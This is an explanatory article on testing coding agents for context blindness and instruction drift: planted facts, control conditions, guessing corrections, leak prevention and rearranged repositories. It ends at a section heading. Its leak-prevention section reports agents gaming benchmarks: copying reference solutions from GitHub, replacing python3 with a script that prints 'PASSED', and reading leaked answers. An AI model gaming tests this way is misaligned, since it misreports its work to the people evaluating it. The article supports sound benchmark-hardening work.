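# Context blindness and instruction drift in coding agents: how to design tests for each

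## What are context blindness and instruction drift?

Context blindness and instruction drift are two ways a coding agent can go wrong. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. It shows context blindness when it edits code without obtaining or using a required fact it could have found, such as a rounding rule in a configuration file it never opened. It shows instruction drift when, late in a task, it breaks an instruction it followed earlier and that still applies. In both cases the finished code may run and pass its tests, so the usual measure of success can miss them.

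### How a coding agent works

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, supplies its instructions and tools and manages its input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results is called its trajectory.

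The prompt therefore grows with every step, but each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can handle in one query, including its own answer. As the conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary or other shorter stand-in, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary in Claude Code keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

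The default context is everything the harness gives the model before the agent opens any file itself. According to Bolin, the default context in Codex contains general instructions for the model, tool definitions, a description of which folders and network connections the agent may use, any instructions the user has added, the current folder and finally the request. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code loads a project instruction file called CLAUDE.md, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the names or short descriptions of optional tools and skills. Neither list includes the project's source code, so the agent has to open it.

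Instruction files can still contain a lot of information about the project. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories (a repository holds a software project's files and their history). Test procedures (75.9%), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%) were among the most common contents. To find out whether an agent looked for a fact, one must first check that no instruction file had already supplied it.

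A fact can reach an edit in three ways. The user or the harness can put it in the prompt, the agent can read it during the task, or the model can hold it from training, in what researchers call parametric memory. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, treat prompt and reading together as recent context and write the shortfall at an edit *e* as

D(e) = | C(e) \ (R ∪ K) |

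Here C(e) is the set of facts that the edit needs, R is the set of facts in the context at the time of the edit, and K is the set of facts in parametric memory. D(e), called coherence debt, is the number of needed facts that are in neither R nor K. Because the formula takes the union of R and K, it implies that a fact from either source should work equally well.

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries, so that no model could know them from training, and asked models to update code from version 1 of each library to version 2. Each update had 12 checked requirements. Without files or tools, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials. With the exact rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all twelve. Supplying the missing information therefore prevented most of the errors, but some remained that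 had another cause. The models in the 154 trials couldn't look anything up, so the result doesn't show how often an agent with tools fails to look.

### A billing service as an example

Suppose a billing service has eight modules: invoices, payments, refunds, credits, discounts, taxes, subscriptions and reports. The user asks the agent to write a refund calculation and convert each module to use it. The user also gives two standing instructions, which are stated once and apply to every later step. The agent must add a line to the changelog for each module it changes (a commission rule, or a rule to do something), and it must not change the folder `legacy/` (an omission rule, or a rule not to do something). The configuration file `config/billing.yaml` contains the company's rule that refunds round down to a multiple of five cents, but the prompt does not mention this.

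Suppose a customer has paid 20.00 for thirty days and cancels with ten days left. The agent writes a function that rounds a third of the price, 6.666…, to the nearest cent, a common convention, and returns 6.67. The correct refund is 6.65 under the rounding rule in the configuration file. This is a blind edit because the agent never opened that file, although searching the repository for "refund" or "rounding" would have found it.

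Now suppose the agent works through the modules in order and adds a changelog line after each of the first five. It then converts the taxes module and moves on to subscriptions without adding a line, though nobody has withdrawn the instruction. This is a drifting edit if the agent would have added the line had it started with the taxes module.

That proviso is part of the definition, because a faulty edit alone does not reveal its cause. Each failure is best defined by what would have changed the outcome. For blindness, the test is a supplied-fact control, which repeats the same task with the rounding rule in the prompt. If the agent now returns 6.65, the missing fact caused the error. If it still returns 6.67, something else did. For drift, the test is a fresh-session control. The tester takes the repository as it stood after the fifth module, opens a new session, restates the standing instructions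 and asks for only the taxes module. If the agent now writes the line in that module, something about the long session caused the earlier omission.

A model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. "Vanishes" has to mean that the failure becomes rare over repeated runs. Both controls also change more than one thing. Adding a rounding rule to the prompt supplies a value but also alerts the agent that rounding matters. Starting a fresh session removes the long history but also moves the instruction close to the step where it applies. The controls therefore classify failures by what fixes them, without establishing what causes them.

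A tester can test for context blindness by placing a fact the agent needs for an edit outside its default context. To detect instruction drift, the tester scores each rule at every step where the agent could break it.

### How others use the terms

Neither term has a settled definition in research. "Context blindness" appears mostly in vendors' writing. *The Context Gap* (Shah, 2025), an article on the website of the coding-tool company Augment Code, uses it for assistants that cannot see beyond the current file. That is a limit of the tool, whereas the agent in the billing service could have opened the configuration file at any time. Bitloops' *Why LLMs are structurally blind*, also a vendor's page, uses "structural blindness" for an agent that reads only one file and breaks the code that depends on it. xu xu's blog post *Why Codex's Context Compression Breaks at Scale* uses "Context Blindness"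 for a different fault, in which the harness compresses the project so heavily that the agent refers to a function that no longer exists.

Research on "instruction drift" began with chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own opening instruction, such as always to reply in French. In each of eight rounds, they asked one copy a probe question and scored whether its answer still followed its instruction. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to adopt the other chatbot's. The model is now old and the chats involved no file editing, but tests of coding agents can use the same design, measuring the same rule repeatedly as the session gets longer.

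Since then, papers on agents have used "drift" for several other things. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall task. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), coding agents drift when they commit too early to a hypothesis or repeat commands that have failed. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the sense used here with "constraint drift", in which a safety rule loses force as it passes through summaries, delegation and tool calls. That definition covers multi-agent systems and includes widening permissions and missing records as well as disobedience.

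*ContextEcho* (2026) reports on "persona drift", a departure from the assistant's usual manner, in 57 long coding sessions. The change was not always gradual, as it could be present at the earliest position measured and then persist. For this reason, the definition of instruction drift used here doesn't require a gradual change, though the word "drift" suggests one. It requires only that the agent follow an instruction earlier and break it later.

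### Failures that look similar

Blindness is most often confused with plain inability, where the agent has the fact and still writes the wrong code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) examined near misses, attempts that failed between one and four of the decisive tests. In one, the agent had to make a program reject an outdated kind of argument. It learned the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. None of the near misses examined failed for lack of a fact that an instruction file could have supplied. In the billing service, an agent that reads well but programs poorly might open `config/billing.yaml` and apply the rule to each day's share before adding the shares, which gives 6.50. Putting the rule in the prompt would not help, because the agent already had it.

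An ambiguous request can also produce a plausible wrong value. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to "show churned users" and counts everyone without a login in thirty days, although the organisation defines churn differently. The paper classifies this as a case of ill-defined instructions. It would be context blindness if the organisation's definition were in a document the agent could access, but if nobody had written the definition down, the agent could not have found it by reading. Similarly, if the repository has no rounding rule for refunds, 6.67 is as defensible as 6.65, and a test that accepts only one of them measures the tester's preference.

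An agent that breaks one instruction to obey a conflicting one has not drifted. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in repositories, deliberately puts rules that agents often break in the opening instructions and pairs them with user requests that push the other way. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, settles some conflicts in advance by ranking the two rules, so that the agent passes if it upholds the higher one. Information can conflict too. When Mohammadi and colleagues put a written coding standard beside working code that contradicted it, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where it prescribed the worse code. If an agent obeys an outdated standard after reading every relevant file, its error is not context blindness.

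Finally, an agent may ignore a rule from the first step. An agent that never writes a changelog line for the billing service has a different problem from one that stops after five. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) scored rules turn by turn and found cases of decline as well as rules that a model kept poorly throughout. A Mistral Large model kept one omission rule in 73% of cases at turn 5 and in 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 397B kept one commission rule in only 47% of cases at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 25, while Nemotron 120B improved on the same rule from 43% to 87%. A tester who looked only at turn 25 would treat the Mistral and Qwen results as the same failure, although Qwen was already breaking its rule about half the time at turn 5. Mistral also broke its rule in about a quarter of cases at turn 5, and those count as drift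 only if it had kept the rule before then.

### Why a final test result can hide both

Most evaluations of coding agents run tests on the finished code. *OPRD* (2026), which proposes a training method for such agents, represents this as a verifier that inspects the repository's final state and returns 1 or 0. Suppose the billing service's test suite has one refund case, in which a customer paid 20.00 for thirty days and cancels with fifteen left. The refund is 10.00 under either rounding rule, so the blind function passes. The drifting agent also passes, because no test checks the changelog. An agent could even edit a file in `legacy/` and restore it before finishing, and the final repository would not show the breach.

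Zhu and colleagues attached rules about the scope of changes, the order of work, testing and reporting to 358 repository tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, followed 70.1% of the individual rules and satisfied every scored item in 19.0% of tasks. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, adding the rules raised the task completion rate by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, so completion rates barely reflected how often agents broke the rules. These figures are not rates of drift, because a broken rule counts against the agent whether or not it had followed that rule earlier in the task.

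Some instructions have no effect on the final output, so only the agent's trajectory can show whether it complied. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. Context blindness is also hard to detect from the output alone. For *CONTEXTBENCH*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people mark the relevant code for 1,136 tasks because, they argue, final success gives little insight into how agents retrieve and use context. But a record of what the agent read is not conclusive either, since a model may know a popular library from training and edit correctly without opening the file.

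A failed test also says little about the cause. Mohammadi and colleagues list four causes that produce the same failed test: the agent never obtained a required fact, it relied on an outdated version, another agent had the fact and did not pass it on, or the agent made a speculative edit that later evidence contradicted. A missing fact is usually hard to notice in the work itself, too. In their experiments, agents often guessed the value or created the missing file themselves, and the result can look complete either way, as with a refund of 6.67 rather than 6.65.

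## How do you build a task that needs a file the agent was not given?

A tester can plant the required fact, that is, write it into the repository for the purpose of the test. The tester then knows which value the edit needs, where that value is and what the code returns without it. Building such a task takes five steps:

1. Choose a fact that the agent can neither guess nor remember.
2. Put it in one file.
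3. Leave a fair trail to that file.
4. Hide the tests that would reveal it.
5. Run the task with no files, with the fact in its file, and with the fact in the prompt.

### Choosing the fact

The five-cent rounding rule in the billing service is a realistic required fact but a poor one to plant, because there are only a few common ways to round a refund and an agent could guess the right one. If a customer paid 20.00 for thirty days and cancels with ten left, the refund is 6.67 rounded to the nearest cent, 6.66 rounded down to the cent, and 6.65 rounded either to the nearest five cents or down to five cents. A test that expects 6.65 passes an agent that wrongly rounds to the nearest five cents. A second customer with eleven days left separates the last two rules, because rounding to the nearest five cents gives 7.35 and rounding down gives 7.30. For each wrong rule an agent might plausibly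 choose, the tests need a case where it gives a different result from the correct rule.

An arbitrary number is much harder to guess. Suppose the company deducts a handling fee from every refund, and `config/billing.yaml` sets the fee at 137 cents. An agent couldn't infer that number from any convention. If the tester picked it at random from 100 to 999, a guess in that range has a 1 in 900 chance of being right.

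The tester should draw the planted number with an ordinary random-number generator, because a language model may pick a number that the agent under test is also likely to pick. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of each answer directly for 18 model families with downloadable parameters. The versions trained to follow instructions almost never chose either end of the range and largely avoided multiples of ten. One of them, gemma-3-4b, put practically all its probability on 17 when the range was 1 to 30 and its answer had to begin in a fixed form.

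An agent may also remember a fact about a well-known repository and use it in an edit without opening any file. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the repository's name, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from twelve public Python projects, the best model named a correct file in 76% of cases. On popular repositories outside that set, the best results were only slightly above 50%.

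Renaming the functions in a real library keeps the task realistic while making the names new to the model. *SE-Bench* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, so that `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`. It kept only tasks that three different models had solved with ordinary NumPy, so difficulty was unlikely to explain a later failure. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved none of the renamed tasks without documentation, even with 64 attempts at each. With the relevant documentation in the prompt, it solved 85.3% of the tasks that needed one function and 70.5% of those that needed several. In many of the remaining failures, the model wrote names like `zwc.mean`, which attach the old function name to the new package. A remembered name can evidently interfere even when the correct one is in the prompt. A wholly invented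 fact avoids this because the model has no older version to remember.

### Placing the fact and leaving a trail

The value should appear in exactly one file. The tester should search the whole repository for it, including documentation, sample data and commit history, and record the first prompt the harness sends, in case an instruction file already contains the value. The tester should also check that the value can't be confused with another number by coincidence. In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues planted a secret integer in each of eight groups of files. They rejected any set in which two integers were equal or one was small enough to be confused with a group's number. Two of the eight sets they drew failed this check.

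An agent can write a program that uses a value the agent never saw. If the refund function loads `refund_fee_cents` from the configuration file each time it runs, the agent needs to know the setting's name but not the amount. Mohammadi and colleagues prevented this by requiring the value as a literal number and forbidding an import. In the billing service, that requirement would penalise good practice, since programmers usually load a setting instead of copying it. The tester can accept either a literal number or a loaded setting, as long as the setting's name is also hard to guess.

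A tester can learn about the agent from a failure only if the task gives the agent a fair trail to what the tests require. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software changes. They found 141 tasks whose main defect was that the hidden tests required something the instruction never stated. They repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. One repaired task asked for the name of a macOS application whose name could not be read. Agents used the folder name instead, as instructed, and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system had solved the task before the repair, which added an instruction to drop the ending. All five systems solved it afterward.

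The engineers required each instruction to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, without saying how the reference solution produces it. A test of context blindness deliberately breaks this rule. To remain fair, it must check only behaviours that appear either in the prompt or in a file that an ordinary search would reach.

The task measures different things depending on how much the prompt reveals. If the prompt says to deduct the handling fee, the agent knows that it lacks a number, and a search for "fee" will find it. If the prompt doesn't mention a fee, the agent must discover that there is one. The second version is closer to the way real work goes wrong, but it needs a pointer to the fee in files that the agent must open anyway. For example, the `invoices` module that the agent has to convert could contain a comment that refunds are subject to the charges in `config/billing.yaml`.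 A tester can run both versions and compare how often the agent finds the fee.

A person can check whether the trail is good enough by attempting the task. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer implement the new instruction for each repaired SWE-Bench Pro task without having seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that implementation passed the hidden tests. Similarly, the designer of a planted-fact task can give the prompt and the repository to a competent programmer who doesn't know about the planted fee. If the programmer also leaves the fee out, the trail is too faint.

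Agents often miss necessary files in real repositories as well. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) logged agents on 287 samples from real coding work, each marked with the files the agent needed. In 27–35% of samples, the agents never touched any of those files. So if agents rarely find a planted fact, that doesn't prove the trail was unfair. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because touching one relevant file is easier than obtaining one particular fact.

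### Hiding the tests

The tests that grade an edit usually contain the answer. Suppose a test checks that a customer who paid 20.00 for thirty days and cancels with fifteen left is refunded 8.63. The unused half is worth 10.00, so any agent that reads the test can work out that the fee is 1.37. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld the tests in their experiment with secret integers for this reason. In another part of the study, excerpts of test names in the prompts turned out to reveal the rules, so the researchers replaced the excerpts with a count of tests per file.

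The agent should not be able to run the hidden tests either. Even if it sees only "pass" or "fail", it can try each possible value in turn, and with four values it needs at most four attempts. The repository can keep visible tests for other behaviour, as long as they pass whether or not the agent has found the fact.

### Running the three conditions

Each condition uses the same request, model and hidden tests.

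| Condition | What the agent gets | Expected pass rate | A likely reason if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No files | The request alone | The rate of lucky guesses | If higher, the model remembers the fact or something leaks it |
| Fact in a file | The request, the repository and tools | Between the other two | If as low as the first, the agent never finds the fact or the trail is too faint |
| Fact in the prompt | The same, plus the value | Close to 100% | If lower, the task is too hard or the tests are faulty |

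Taking away all the files removes more than the planted fact. An agent that can read the rest of the billing service may guess better than one that has nothing to read, so a useful fourth condition is to give the agent the repository with only the value blanked out. The tester must also blank out any instruction that depends on that value. In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed a written coding standard but left a line in every task telling the agent to reread it. Those runs measured how agents react to a pointer to a missing file, so they rebuilt the condition.

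These conditions determine the coherence debt, which is the number of needed facts in C(e) that are in neither the context R nor parametric memory K. Inventing the fact keeps it out of K, withholding the files keeps it out of R, and putting it in the prompt adds it to R. Suppose the refund edit needs the fee, the unit in which the service stores money and the name of the function that looks up prices. An agent that has read the pricing code but not the configuration file has two of these three facts, so its coherence debt is 1.

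C(e) depends on the tests and on how the agent writes the code. For example, an agent that copies the fee needs the amount, but one that loads it needs the name of the setting. When the fact is planted, the tester knows these alternatives in advance. In an ordinary repository, someone would have to work them out for each possible solution.

A log of the files an agent read can't replace a planted fact, because it doesn't show what the model remembers. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that an estimate based only on reading overstates the number of missing facts by exactly the number of required facts that came from memory. They checked this in a simulation of 1,089 edits that each needed two to six facts, covering every combination of read, remembered and missing facts. No fact was missing in 124 of the edits, but the estimate was above zero in 119 of those. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified,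 whose repositories the models probably knew, a score based on recent reading separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. That score only followed import links between files, so it may also have left out relevant files.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of conditions for questions about code. It tested four models with no repository, with the code stripped of comments and documentation, and with the full repository. It had 528 questions answerable from the code alone and 100 that needed the documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, restoring the documentation raised scores by 0.071 on the questions that needed it and by less than 0.01 on the others. The code-only questions act as a control, showing that removing documentation did little harm where the answer didn't depend on it. A planted-fact test can include a similar control by adding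 edits that don't need the fact, which should succeed equally often wherever the fact is.

### Correcting for guessing

When the fact has only a few possible values, some agents pass by luck. Let *g* be the number of equally likely values and *f* the finding rate, the share of runs in which the agent obtains the fact. Suppose that agents who find it always pass and that the others guess. The pass rate *p* is then

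p = f + (1 − f)/g

and solving for *f* gives

f = (p − 1/g) / (1 − 1/g).

With four possible values and a pass rate of 70%, *f* is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 runs, the agent finds the fact in 60 and guesses in 40, and 10 of those guesses are right.

The chance of passing by guessing depends on how many values the tests can distinguish. If they check only the customer with ten days left, two of the four rounding rules pass, so a guess succeeds half the time. The same 70% pass rate would then mean that only 40% of agents had found the rule.

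The formula works even if agents favor some guesses over others, as the experiments with random numbers show they do, provided the tester draws a new planted value for each run, with equal probability for each of the g possible values. If an agent guesses value *v* with probability r(v), its chance of being right is the sum of r(v) × 1/g over all values, which equals 1/g because the r(v) add up to 1. This no longer holds if every run uses the same value. If that value were the rule "down to five cents" and agents nearly always guessed "nearest cent", almost no guess would succeed, and the formula would subtract too much.

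It also subtracts too much when an agent reports that it is blocked instead of guessing, as some models do. The opposite error arises when an agent finds the fact and still fails. The two control conditions can correct for this. If *q* is the pass rate with the fact unavailable and *s* the pass rate with the fact in the prompt, then

f = (p − q) / (s − q).

If *s* is 90% in the example above, the estimate of *f* rises from 60% to 69%. This calculation assumes agents use a fact equally well whether they find it or receive it.

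Small values of *g* also make the estimate less certain. With 40 runs and a 70% pass rate, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The correction raises it to about 10 points when there are four possible values and about 14 when there are two. With 900 values, the correction changes the result by less than a tenth of a point, so planting an unguessable number is better than correcting for a guessable one.

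### Invented and renamed libraries

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries that left an agent almost nothing to guess. One of them, Kestrix, is a Python library whose second version replaces `Schema` with `kestrix.Model` and `strict = True` with `mode = 'strict'`. Each library had three files to edit and a change log with the rules, and a program checked four requirements in each file. Of the 300 trials with the facts supplied, only one met fewer than nine of the twelve requirements, and in that trial the agent wrote a description instead of the files. None of the 154 trials without files succeeded, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.4%.

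An invented name doesn't guarantee a score of zero without the file. In a fifth library, Flareforge, the update followed a pattern common in Rust and Elm. Models from five families most often met three of the 12 requirements by analogy, without seeing the rules. Testers can catch such a task before relying on it by running the no-file condition first.

The high scores with the facts supplied could be inflated, because a model can pass a check for particular names by copying them from the change log into code that doesn't work. The researchers therefore also required the files to parse or pass a type check, and compared the best outputs with updates they had written by hand. They describe the two conditions as a calibration that sets the bottom and top of the scale.

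The same study measured how much memory helps when the library is real. Pydantic is a widely used Python library for checking data, and its second version changed many names and rules. The researchers asked models to update two web applications from version 1 to version 2 without files or tools, and ran 79 tests on the result. In 32 of 36 trials, the code passed the same 53 tests. The researchers then renamed the library's parts without changing its behaviour, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. With the new names, the code passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials across seven model families.

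The fall from 53 to 24 suggests how much the models had relied on the familiar names. The 24 tests that still passed cover ordinary web application wiring, which a model can write without knowing the renamed rules. The other 55 depend on those rules, so a score of 24 out of 79 doesn't mean that the models knew 30% of what was missing. Scoring only the tests that fail without the fact and pass with it is clearer, and choosing them in pilot runs keeps luck in the main runs from affecting the choice.

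Renaming only part of a library makes failures harder to interpret. In 52 further trials, the researchers renamed 5, 10 or 19 symbols. Models used only the new name for 30% of the symbols when there were 5, and for 18% when there were 10 or 19. They mixed old and new names for 8%, 35% and 39% of the symbols, respectively. An edit in such a task may fail because the model used the old name from memory, even though it had seen the new one.

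### Withholding facts a few at a time

The secret-integer experiment measured the damage from missing facts more finely. Each of the eight groups had one secret integer, stored in its own file, and three code files that depended on it. The first code file had to contain the integer, the second a value derived from it, and the third a value derived from the second file's value. Each group had four tests, so a complete solution passed all 32. The researchers removed the integer from 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 groups, either by deleting its file or by replacing the file's contents with a stub of the same length. They ran six trials for each combination.

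The median scores were 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0, whether the file was deleted or replaced. In a separate series of 30 trials, they removed the integers from the part of the repository assigned to a worker agent, and the average scores were 32.0, 24.0, 16.7, 8.0 and 0.0. Five combinations of model and harness also passed all the tests when every integer was available and none when every integer was missing. With four integers missing, four of the combinations passed 50% of the tests and the fifth passed 53%.

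This straight line is largely a result of the design, because the groups share no facts, each has the same number of tests, and no test needs more than one integer. An agent that completes every group whose integer it can find, and never guesses the missing ones, will fail four tests for each missing integer. Within a group, though, one missing integer spoils three files and all four tests.

Suppose instead that each of 32 tests needed the integers of two groups, with the tests spread as evenly as possible over all pairs. If an agent made no other mistakes, its expected score would fall much faster.

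| Integers missing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed in the experiment | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected if each test needed two groups | 32 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0 |

Real repositories contain both kinds of dependence, so the straight line is not a law about software.

Even with this design, an agent could have copied a wrong number into the intact groups, used up its effort looking for missing files, or given up altogether. If the researchers removed the first few integers in order, an agent working through the groups met only broken ones, concluded from two of them that the rest were broken too, and stopped. They therefore chose at random which groups to remove integers from. Missing integers in some groups then did almost no harm to the others.

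The line is also a good check on the task itself. If removing an integer had made fewer than four tests fail, agents would have been guessing it or finding it elsewhere, and if more had failed, the groups would not have been independent. A designer who plants several facts can remove them a few at a time and check for either problem before drawing conclusions about an agent.

### Finding leaks

Mohammadi and colleagues had to discard runs from four earlier versions of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model runs, because they left at least one source of answers readable: answer keys, neighbouring tasks, files from other trials or the scripts that generated the tasks. The final version blocked the whole project folder except for an empty folder for the current trial and the settings the program needed to start. The rest of the machine stayed readable, but it did not contain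 the invented rules.

A strict sandbox can break a harness, and the resulting failures are not evidence about the model. Codex could not start in the final version, so the researchers left it out of the main results with supplied facts. In the withholding runs, another harness, opencode, ignored the folder it was given and searched the surrounding repository for its task. The researchers excluded those runs instead of scoring them as zero.

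Audits of other benchmarks suggest several more precautions:

- Remove the repository's later history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that public SWE-Bench Pro containers included future commits, so an ordinary `git show` command could display the solution. Removing them lowered the scores of three models by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. The same applies to a value that the tester blanks out, because an earlier commit still contains it.

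- Restrict the network. In an early round of Dan and colleagues' review, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. Only 237 of those successes held up once they had blocked the site. Their final setup lets the agent's environment reach only the model itself. An invented fact is safer than a real one here, but only until the tester publishes it.

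- Start each run from a clean copy. The checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, includes clearing all data from earlier tasks. KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor code, had left correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.

- Grade in a fresh environment. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could score a pass without editing any source code if it replaced the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED". They now save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a new copy of the repository and run the tests there.

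- Submit known solutions before testing any agent. In SWE-Bench Pro V2 the reference solution passes every task and an empty one fails every task. The second check matters because, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues found, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. For the billing service, the tester should also submit a refund function that is correct except that it deducts no fee. If that function passes, the tests can't detect the blind edit.

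## How can existing repositories be turned into tests of context blindness?

Planting a fact lets the tester control what is missing, but someone has to invent the fact and fit it into working code. Public repositories already contain thousands of connected files, and existing benchmarks pair them with bug reports and tests. A tester can alter such a repository so that a fix depends on more files. The tester can also leave the repository unchanged, mark the code that a fix depends on, and score whether the agent finds it.

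### Why fixing a bug rarely takes wide reading

Most benchmarks for coding agents test whether the agent can resolve an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents opened on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A file counted only if the agent saw its contents, not just its name in a folder listing. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 read more widely, but it still opened at most three files in 55.7% of the issues it solved.

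Opening a single file is a fault only when the task requires more. According to earlier work that the paper cites, more than 80% of these tasks need edits to only one file. The issue text often points to that file's name, and a model that remembers the project may already know where to look. An agent that never looked beyond the first plausible file could therefore score well, and few tasks would reveal its context blindness.

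### Moving facts further away

RepoMirage keeps each issue and its tests but rearranges the repository around them, so that facts that were near the faulty code end up in other files. It makes three changes, shown here on the billing service with simplified names.

| Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Route imports through a chain | `refunds.py` contains `import json` | `refunds.py` contains `from proxy_a1 import dep_x as _m1`. The file `proxy_a1.py` imports from another proxy file, and so on through four layers to the real `json` |
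| Disguise the target file | `refunds.py` contains the refund code | `flux_cinder.py` contains the refund code. A folder called `refunds/` loads it, and faulty near-copies sit beside it |
| Move constants out | `refunds.py` contains `if days > 30:` | The line reads `if days > deps["k7"]:`, and `dependency_1.json` contains `"k7": 30` |

The import chains lead only to modules outside the repository, such as Python's `json`, because rerouting the project's internal imports could break them. The rest of the program still works after the disguise, since other files can import `refunds` and reach the folder that loads the real code. In one altered copy of Django, a web framework, `forms.py` became `flux_cinder_hh.py`. The near-copies differ from the real file in small ways, such as a reversed condition. The program never runs them, so fixing one doesn't change how the program behaves.

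The researchers ran each altered repository's existing tests to confirm that the alterations had not broken working behaviour. They also applied the reference fix to the original code, made the same alterations, and confirmed that the tests for the issue passed. Without this second check, a fall in scores could mean that the alterations had made some tasks impossible.

### What happened to the agents

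Li and colleagues ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works through shell commands. The average solve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Every model solved fewer issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38.4% to 18.2%. Each alteration lowered the solve rate on its own, and the three together lowered it further.

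Failing to look through the repository is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened an average of 17.3 files per task even in the unaltered repositories, while GPT-5 opened 2.8, yet both models' scores fell by about 16 percentage points.

The researchers then wrote tasks directly about the altered structure. They kept the issues whose reference fix changes several files and gave each of the other repositories one of three new tasks.

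| Task | What the agent must do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-file issue | Fix an issue whose reference solution changes several files | 17.9% |
| Broken chain | Restore erased links in the import chains | 17.2% |
| Disguised target | Make the folder load the real file and not a near-copy | 28.3% |
| Lost keys | Match values in the JSON files to the names that the code uses | 33.9% |

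The average across all the tasks was 25.3%. The paper compares this with the original 66.8%, but only the multi-file issues are the same task before and after. On those, the eight models averaged about 35% in the unaltered repositories, so the alterations roughly halved an already low rate. The other three rows measure new skills. An agent with the lost-keys task can open every relevant file and still match the values wrongly, so 25.3% doesn't measure how often agents find the facts. The models' ranking also changed. MiniMax-M2.7 was the best at ordinary issues, with 78.2%, but scored only 14.8% across these tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 41.4%.

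The trajectories of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest the problem was that both agents looked at more code without turning it into a fix. They spent a larger share of their steps reading before the first edit. After reading or searching once, they were more likely than before to do so again and less likely to start editing. The paper calls this "exploration drift", which is unrelated to instruction drift.

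To test this explanation, the researchers added a description of the scheme to the prompt. It covered the renamed files, the near-copies and the chain of files beginning with `proxy_`, but did not identify the file to edit. GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% on broken chains and from 36.8% to 61.8% on lost keys. The researchers conclude that the agents could reach the necessary files but could not organise what they found. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the agents did better because they knew somebody had rearranged the repository on purpose. Few programmers would otherwise expect four layers of files between a module and `json`.

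RepoAnchor, the researchers' proposed remedy, has one agent explore the repository before another edits it. The first agent reads the code, runs small checks and summarizes the relevant files, how they connect and what remains unclear, but it is not allowed to fix anything. The second agent receives the summary with the task and edits the code. Success rose for all four models tested, on all four kinds of task, and on multi-file issues the gain was larger than the gain from the description of the scheme. The improvement may not come entirely from exploring first. The exploring agent is also told not to trust file names, which is useful advice in a repository full of near-copies, and two agents can do more work than one.

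### Blindness or strange code?

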